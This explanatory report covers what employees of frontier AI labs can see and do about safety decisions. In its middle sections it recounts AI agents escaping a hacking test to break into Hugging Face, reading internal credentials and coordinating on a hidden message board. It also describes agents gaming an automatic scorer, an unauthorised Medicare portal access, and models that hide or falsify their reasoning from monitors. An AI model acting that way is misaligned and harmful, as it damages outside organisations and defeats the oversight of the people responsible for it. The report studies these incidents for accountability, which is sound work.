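# What employees of frontier AI labs can see and do about safety decisions

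## Who works at the frontier labs, and which decisions concern safety?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known Western ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each decides, mostly in private, how to test its models for dangerous abilities, when to release them and what to disclose. Outsiders tend to learn of these decisions afterwards, from documents that the company itself writes. People who work at a lab may learn earlier, and a debate has grown up over how much they can see and what they can do when they think their employer is wrong. In that debate an "insider" is a current or former employee or contractor of a frontier lab. (Securities law uses the same word more narrowly, for people with unpublished information that could move a share price.)

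### The five labs and their staff

OpenAI was founded in 2015 and makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI researchers, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, is based in London and makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, develops its Muse models in a separate division. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, now owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

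The most reliable headcount is for Anthropic, which grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the registration statement cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Companies file these statements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, and they risk legal liability for false figures. The growth means that at least four in five of Anthropic's staff at the end of September 2026 had been there for 21 months or less.

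Employees at the other four labs are harder to count. OpenAI is still private and doesn't have to publish regular headcounts, so estimates of its size rely on press reports and executives' remarks. The remaining three labs are part of much larger companies, whose totals include many people who don't work on frontier models, such as advertising salespeople at Google and Meta and rocket engineers at SpaceX.

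It is even less clear how many of these people work on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked each company roughly how many full-time technical staff its safety research teams had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. xAI did not return the survey, and the published assessment found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. The assessment used material gathered up to 3 June 2026, so it could have missed a small team that xAI never publicised.

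Anthropic's study of its own workforce found that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of employees within a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to the summary in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. If 56% of 5,300 employees are technical, Anthropic has about 3,000 technical staff. That is a rough upper limit on its number of technical safety researchers, who make up an unknown share of the technical staff.

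Even an exact count of safety staff would depend on what a company calls safety. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to count staff working on product safety, such as filters against misuse, separately from those doing long-range research, such as the study of a model's inner workings. It also told them to count each person once, by primary team. This method leaves out an engineer who spends one day a week testing for dangerous abilities, and a company can raise its total by renaming a team.

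Headcounts also measure less of the work than they used to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week. Anthropic measured this itself shortly before it sold shares, and an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's. Still, a lab's staff now supervise a good deal of work done by AI agents.

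### Kinds of insider

Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, build systems to monitor the models, and study whether they deceive their developers. Capability researchers design the training that makes models stronger. Product engineers turn a finished model into a chatbot or a coding tool and run its filters and logs. Policy staff deal with governments and help write the company's published commitments.

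Employees' legal protection also depends on their job. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher clearly qualifies, but a capability researcher who discovers the same danger may not, and would then have to rely on more general law.

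Contractors label data, attack models to find their weaknesses or supply specialist knowledge, often through an agency and without shares in the lab. Former employees no longer see new evidence or fear dismissal, but their confidentiality duties usually continue and many still own shares. Outside testing organisations are a borderline case. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that their pre-release test results are covered by a nondisclosure agreement or need OpenAI's approval for publication.

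### Safety frameworks, system cards and internal deployment

A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. A typical rule requires tighter security or restricted access once a model crosses a threshold, such as giving real help towards a biological weapon. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that large developers in California must publish a framework and follow it, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales, based on its revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Of the four labs that answered the Future of Life Institute, only Google DeepMind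 said its framework was fully implemented.

A system card is a lab's own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published with the model. Google calls it a model card. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over which findings from outside testers go into the card. Google DeepMind added that it had fine-tuned Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last safety tests and had not mentioned this in the model card. It called the changes very minor, but readers of the card could not check this.

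Internal deployment is a lab's own use of a model, before or without a public release. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes development access, for teams that test or improve a model, from broad deployment, in which many teams use it for ordinary work. Broad deployment has become very large. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the company's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, had exceeded its monthly personnel costs (excluding shares) by April. Both figures come from Anthropic's amended share filing, which Rai cites in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

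### The decisions, in the order they arise

For each model, a lab must decide whether to train it, which tests to run and for how long, whether to let its own staff use it, whether to release it and with what safeguards, and what to tell governments and the public. The stages overlap, because researchers test unfinished versions during training and staff can start using a model before testing ends.

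Training the next model becomes a safety decision when the model might cross a threshold for which the lab doesn't yet have adequate safeguards. The lab can wait, or it can go ahead and expect to have the safeguards in time. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause in such a case, and that all four have since weakened or dropped their pledges, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Pausing can also be expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. Many of its agreements are non-cancellable or require payment regardless of use, Daily Sabah reports, so during a pause the company would still be paying for computing power it wasn't using.

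How a lab chooses to test a model can change the results. One choice is whether to train a copy of the model further on dangerous tasks, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had not done this for GPT-5.5. It had instead tested a version without the usual refusals, which it considered enough for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it does not publish. That position is defensible as long as nobody steals the weights.

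Labs also decide how long evaluators have access to a model before release. Kodama and Chen note that the European Union's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, recommends at least twenty business days. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest period they had given any outside evaluator, two chose "more than two weeks" over the next option, more than three weeks, so both fell short of the roughly four weeks that the Code recommends.

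The third decision, on internal use, used to attract little attention because most people thought a model became dangerous once the public had it. But OpenAI wrote in its survey answers that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could plausibly copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, if it had a tendency to try. If broad internal use comes before the outside tests, staff are working with a model whose dangers nobody independent has examined. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use "rather than after".

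When deciding whether and how to release a model, a lab can offer it to everyone or only to selected customers, add filters for dangerous requests, publish the weights, or hold the model back. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group on these decisions. Governments can also intervene. Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to its hacking-capable Mythos model, in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5's suspension on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute.

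Labs must now report some information to governments, and Kodama and Chen set out the deadlines. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European code calls for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, to be reported within five days. But someone in the company must first decide whether an event counts as an incident, which leaves plenty of room for judgement. Google DeepMind's framework commits the company only to "aim to share" information with governments when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

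### The terms of employment

Most American employees work at will, meaning that either side may end the job at any time for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. An employer can therefore dismiss a critic without proving misconduct, and a critic who suspects the dismissal was punishment must show that the reason for it was unlawful. Google DeepMind's London staff have more protection, because British law requires an employer to have a fair reason for dismissing someone who has served a qualifying period. Technology companies also commonly require staff to sign confidentiality agreements that cover code, research plans and test results, the same material in which evidence of danger would appear.

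Shares made up nearly two-thirds of the $1.7 billion that Anthropic spent on personnel in its latest reported quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. The two main forms of share-based pay are stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once the holder meets certain conditions. Both usually vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually by staying, commonly over four years. A person who leaves normally keeps what has vested and loses the rest.

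IBTimes UK reports that on 30 June 2026 the holders of Anthropic's outstanding options had a paper gain of $98.2 billion, of which $50.1 billion had vested and about $48 billion had not. Anthropic did not disclose how the gain is divided among individuals, and a few early employees may hold much of it. Still, anyone with a large unvested grant can lose far more than their salary if they lose their job.

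A stock market listing changes when shareholders can sell their shares. Staff of a private company have few ways to sell and often must wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for a buyer and sets the terms. Anthropic completed one in April 2026, worth about $4.66 billion, for selected shareholders who included current and former employees. Control over who may sell gives a private company leverage over former employees, which is relevant to the agreements that silence them. After a listing, shareholders can sell on the open market, subject to an initial lock-up and insider trading rules.

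Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) confirms the date. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and that the lock-up on most existing holders lasts at most 180 days, until mid-May 2027. Money from selling shares makes it easier for employees to resign, but unvested awards give them a reason to stay, which becomes stronger if the share price rises. The shares give staff little formal power, because the special class for employees votes "only on certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

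OpenAI is the only one of the five labs that neither is listed nor has a listed parent. Google's parent company and Meta have traded publicly for many years, and SpaceX listed in June 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised" moment to list and moved the plan to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the first half of that year, but EconoTimes is a minor outlet and the date could easily slip again.

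## What can employees see, and what is hidden from them?

A lab's staff work with models that the public hasn't seen and, in some cases, never will. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when its AI agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and outsiders might still not know about it if the break-in hadn't happened. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff had used the prototype, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026).

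Employees can also read raw test results, while outsiders usually get a score or a summary in a system card. For an AI agent, the raw result is a transcript, which records the agent's actions and often its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). After the incident, OpenAI showed about 1,300 transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) to thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had included more than a hundred.

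Staff also know how long the tests lasted. Some saw OpenAI squeeze GPT-4o's safety testing into a single week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which relays the Washington Post. They may know how much computing power a test or a team gets. OpenAI disclosed that it had let some agents in the July test reason at far greater length than its commercial products allow, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The people who set up the test know how long the transcripts were, but OpenAI had METR remove some of those figures.

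Internal arguments rarely reach the public while they are going on. The New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, describes emails that the newspaper saw. In them, two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Emails like these are better evidence than later recollections because their writers didn't know what was about to happen.

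Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that employees are therefore much better placed than regulators to detect risks. They cite a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, and the comparison with fraud may overstate how much AI employees can detect. Someone who commits fraud knows about it, and often a few colleagues do too, but an AI model may do something dangerous without anyone at the company noticing.

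### How access differs by role

Evaluators, the staff who test models for dangerous abilities, know the exact conditions of a test, including which safeguards the lab has switched off and what instructions the model received. Forlini notes that OpenAI left the July test's prompt out of its report, so outsiders can't judge whether the wording encouraged the agents to go as far as they did. But evaluators may never open a transcript they have access to. In the July test, OpenAI's monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running it that anything was wrong.

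A capability researcher is better placed to see how a model developed its behaviour. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), agents in one OpenAI training run increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. Someone following that run could have noticed this behaviour as it developed, while an evaluator who received the finished model might see it without knowing that training had rewarded it. Some of the misbehaviour that OpenAI later traced back to early May also occurred during training runs, so capability researchers could have spotted it early.

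Product engineers would probably have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. The agents also ran without OpenAI's product safeguards, which the company believes would have recognised the attack as unsafe. The staff who maintained those safeguards therefore had no view of the attack.

Contractors sometimes see a test more closely than the lab's own staff do. In the summer of 2026 Meta disclosed one case, and Anthropic three, in which their models had broken into real organisations during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that both companies traced the problem to Irregular, a contractor that had wrongly allowed the models onto the internet. That is the labs' account, and both have an interest in blaming a supplier. On that account, Irregular could have spotted a mistake affecting the tests of two competing labs,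 which neither lab could easily have seen alone, but it evidently didn't spot it in time. Irregular says it has resolved the issues and is writing new standards for such tests.

### Compartmentalisation

Compartmentalisation means giving each person only the information their work requires. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, has said the company grew more siloed before she left. Hers is one person's account, but it fits a July 2025 Financial Times report on a practice called "tenting". While OpenAI was developing o1, a model it released in 2024, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI tightened security further after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, including by keeping some of its technology on computers with no internet connection and using fingerprint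 scans to control access to parts of its offices.

Labs have good reasons for such controls. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that thieves could take a model's weights or the unwritten know-how used to build it. Each person with access is another a spy can bribe, trick or hack. A hacker once got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed the technical details of their models, according to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, which relays New York Times reporting. More recently, outside researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, according to DT Next's reprint of Frenkel and colleagues' article.

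The forum hack is also evidence against keeping too much from staff. OpenAI told its employees and board about the hack but not the public, and the news took more than a year to come out. A company can evidently share bad news widely with its staff without it quickly reaching the press.

Labs now also have to keep secrets from their own AI agents. Sabin reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A lab can tighten limits on what agents can reach without tightening limits on what employees can learn, but it can easily confuse the two when it is rushing to secure everything.

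Because of compartmentalisation, most employees can't tell whether the lab is keeping its promises. Homewood and colleagues note that the people who carry out a safety framework know far more about it than everyone else, including senior managers, the board and employees with limited visibility. They propose that an independent reviewer check whether the company follows its framework, and that employees receive a lightly redacted copy of the findings under a nondisclosure agreement. A product engineer could then learn whether the lab had run the tests it promised, but not how to build the model.

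### The Hugging Face incident, date by date

Several OpenAI employees knew part of what was happening before the attack began. In late May an internal team noticed agents going onto the internet without permission and an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work in isolation left notes for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which security responders traced to the hacking test and to an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and took it offline. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

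Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting onto the internet, though more precisely, one team knew. OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour doesn't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. Ordinary lapses in communication between teams could cause that failure without any secrecy rule, although strict limits on what teams can share would make it more likely.

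The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The transcripts recorded what the agents were doing, so in principle the evaluators could have known at once. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, far too many for a person to follow, and its automatic monitoring of chains of thought focused on employees' use of AI for coding rather than on research tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate when it already knew what to look for.

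On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It seems very unlikely that OpenAI would have asked this if its security team had known that its own models were responsible. The employees who had seen agents on the internet in May, or the message board in June, now had some reason to suspect a connection, but it isn't known whether any of them did.

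A new alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. By combining their evidence, the two companies could see that OpenAI's agents were the likely attackers. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, only about a day after insiders learned who was responsible.

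Other facts took longer to become public. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention the warnings of May and June. Fortune (2026) noted that three days later neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference in early August, but the public seems to have learned only from the technical report on 26 August that staff had noticed the board before the attack. So for about five weeks, the staff involved were in a position to know that the public account left out something important.

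METR published its findings on the same day. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The three probably read more of the agents' reasoning than most OpenAI employees will. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

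The investigation's limited scope makes it even harder to establish what employees knew. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and METR looked mostly at the last week of that period. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process. The account of which employees noticed what, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### The Medicare portal

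In the Medicare case, insiders knew for much longer before telling the victim. OpenAI's AI gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

Between June and August, perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have raised the alarm. That depends on what "OpenAI learned" means, since in the Hugging Face case one team had seen warning signs weeks before the company as a whole reacted. Starting in August, people at OpenAI knew about the access for at least ten days, and possibly as many as forty, while the Australian government did not. California's 15-day deadline covers only reports to California, and the Medicare case might not meet the state's definition of an incident, but the deadline suggests how long a delay lawmakers consider reasonable.

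An employee who knew in August had information that the affected government lacked and could have used, for instance to check its records or close the gap. We can't tell from the dates how many employees knew. If the news stayed within a small response team, most of OpenAI's staff knew no more than the Australians did.

### What only insiders know, and what nobody knew

Staff across a lab may know when it plans to launch a model, how rushed the testing is and what colleagues are arguing about. Far fewer people know the facts that an investigator would most want. According to The Decoder's summary, METR says an outside inquiry into an agent's misbehaviour should establish, among other things, which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, the answers were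 split among the few users of the prototype, the people who ran the training and the test, and the security staff who handled the alerts. No ordinary job covered all of these, so even a well-placed employee would have had to ask colleagues in other teams.

Some facts weren't known to anyone at the company. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR later concluded that the models had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An employee who leaked OpenAI's best understanding in July would have been wrong about why the models broke in.

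Outsiders have also found activity by OpenAI's AI that its staff had missed. In September an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go beyond what the company had described. The same report covers an incident at RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI employees realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an outside AI safety group, found the activity.

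OpenAI's records probably contained the evidence for much of this, but a lab can have records without knowing what is in them. METR's investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". A lab's own evaluators have many more transcripts to review while also working to release a model.

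## What do employees think about the danger?

Employees who have read the same transcripts can still disagree about how dangerous the next model will be. Nobody knows how opinion is divided inside the labs, because there seems to be no published survey of a representative sample of frontier lab staff about the risk. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has surveyed some staff, but its survey was about obstacles to reporting a concern, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. The evidence of what employees think about the danger consists of public statements by named employees, interviews, anonymous remarks to reporters, and surveys of AI researchers in general.

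### What named employees have said

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", several people who still worked at the labs publicly gave their own views. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to get one (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

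Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks probably knows what his senior colleagues think, but he was giving his impression and didn't cite a count. Senior employees could be more concerned because they know more, or because of when they joined. Anthropic has grown so fast that many of them probably joined when it was small and attracted people who already worried about AI.

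Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". Her remark is about what companies should do, and someone who put the risk of extinction at 1% could agree with it. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all", through near-term risks, long-term risks or both. The Irish Times quotes both of them in its reprint of a New York Times article. Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind since early 2025, announced that he had left and wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" (Wright, 2026, *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*).

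Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test them in conditions where the models think nobody is watching. As a result, he said, models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). If Selsam is right, employees' access to raw test results becomes less valuable with each generation of models, and staff who find those results reassuring have less reason to.

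People in the field call an estimate like Hubinger's a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), so it isn't comparable to a measured failure rate for an aircraft. The figures also refer to different events. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

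Two estimates of extinction risk are comparable only if they cover the same period. A 10% risk over ten years would grow to about 54% by 2100 if the yearly risk stayed constant, so someone who says 10% for the decade may agree with someone who says 50% without a deadline.

### The frominside.ai interviews

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them, has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at frominside.ai. Reuters reported on the interviews in September 2026. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI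 and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

Palisade says it approached these people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented, according to the summary of its account in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. It recorded 22 interviews and had published 12 when SMARTmania wrote about the series. There is no sign that Palisade held back the other ten because they were less alarming, but nobody outside can rule it out until they are published.

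The twelve include nobody from Meta or xAI and only one person from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, who left and went on to lead Palisade itself. The interviews are therefore best read as twelve individual opinions, though viewers can check each speaker's job and interests because the speakers are named. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, asked about the suspicion that such warnings are marketing, said people should distrust what she says because the lab pays her.

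### What employees have told reporters anonymously

Anonymous accounts of worried staff go back at least to March 2024, when Gladstone AI published a report commissioned by the US State Department. Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) says that one person at a lab described what the report called a "lax approach to safety", and another feared that their lab could not contain a highly capable AI that tried to escape. Gladstone named neither the individuals nor their companies. The figure of 200 covers all the experts, so readers can't tell how many lab employees shared any of these worries. The report does show that some insiders feared containment would fail more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

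*Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* (Isaac and Conger, New York Times, September 2026) has better evidence. It quotes a group chat among Anthropic workers that the newspaper saw. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote there about Coxon's statement, though "all" may have meant only the members of the chat. The newspaper also drew on a dozen employees across Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Nine people said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do, and six said that workers were urging top executives to pause development.

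On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the two companies. The sources described models that cheat to score higher in training, and models that hide or falsify their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks.

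An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that employees hold these views.

Two dozen people are a tiny part of the workforce. Twenty-five people would be about 0.5% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. OpenAI's headcount is uncertain, but if it is about the same, they would be 0.24% of the two companies' combined workforce. The real share must be smaller, because some of the sources work elsewhere.

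The main problem is how the sources were chosen, rather than how small a share of employees they were. If Mills had picked 25 employees at random and all 25 had agreed on something, she could have said with 95% confidence that at least 88% of their colleagues agreed too. But a reporter looks for people who know about a dispute and are willing to discuss it, and these people may be unusual. If only 2% of 10,600 employees thought the newest models too dangerous to release, that would still be 212 people, easily enough to supply two dozen sources. The same article could therefore have appeared whether 2% or 90% of employees held that view.

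The sources also told Axios about their colleagues' views, and their accounts are some evidence because they had followed the internal debates. But people tend to hear most from colleagues who think as they do, and "many employees" could mean fifty or five thousand. So the two articles establish that the worry exists at several labs and that some staff have taken it to their executives, but not how common it is. The minimum is higher for the wish to go slower, since Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

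### Surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts project has run several surveys with a stated sample, but they cover AI researchers as a whole, most of whom don't work at a frontier lab. According to Nolan, the typical respondent to its 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. In a survey conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%, which indicates that a minority gave very high figures. SMARTmania reports that 1,489 people answered that question.

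Half of the researchers who answered put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or higher, which makes Nanda and Hubinger look less extreme than the headlines might suggest. But the question those researchers answered covered more than extinction and wasn't limited to ten years.

Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted responded to its latest survey, and those who think the question silly may be the least likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI research association, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to an earlier round. He read the questions and declined because he found many of them written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, nearly everyone who took part in 2023 answered the questions that mentioned extinction, but that doesn't rule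 out bias from people who, like Dietterich, declined the whole survey.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which had less alarming results. Asked to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, only 3% of researchers named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. These percentages call for some caution because they come from a blog post that relays an article in *Nature*, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Even if they are exact, they don't contradict the AI Impacts results, because a researcher who thinks that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and is certain to be used for fraud might name misuse as the biggest worry.

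An older and much smaller survey suggests that answers can depend strongly on where respondents work. In 2021 its organisers approached about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 27 of those who replied named their employer. Respondents estimated the chance that humanity would lose most of the future's value by doing too little technical safety research. The five from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism, gave an average of 70%, while the others gave about 19%, according to *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that staff at Anthropic and Meta hold the same views.

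A survey of 400 randomly chosen Anthropic employees would be enough to estimate what share of the staff holds a view, to within about five percentage points, provided nearly all of them answered honestly. Any lab could run such a survey, but it would also decide whether to publish the result.

### Insiders who are less worried

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe is effectively zero. He has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will build limits into AI systems as they do into other machines. He left Meta before the break-ins of 2026, so he has no inside knowledge of the models responsible.

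Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics until 2020, rejects the talk of extinction for a different reason. In an interview for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she calls it "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape the rules that will bind them. She argues that governments could hold the companies liable under existing law. In her view, the extinction debate distracts from the harm that AI companies should answer for.

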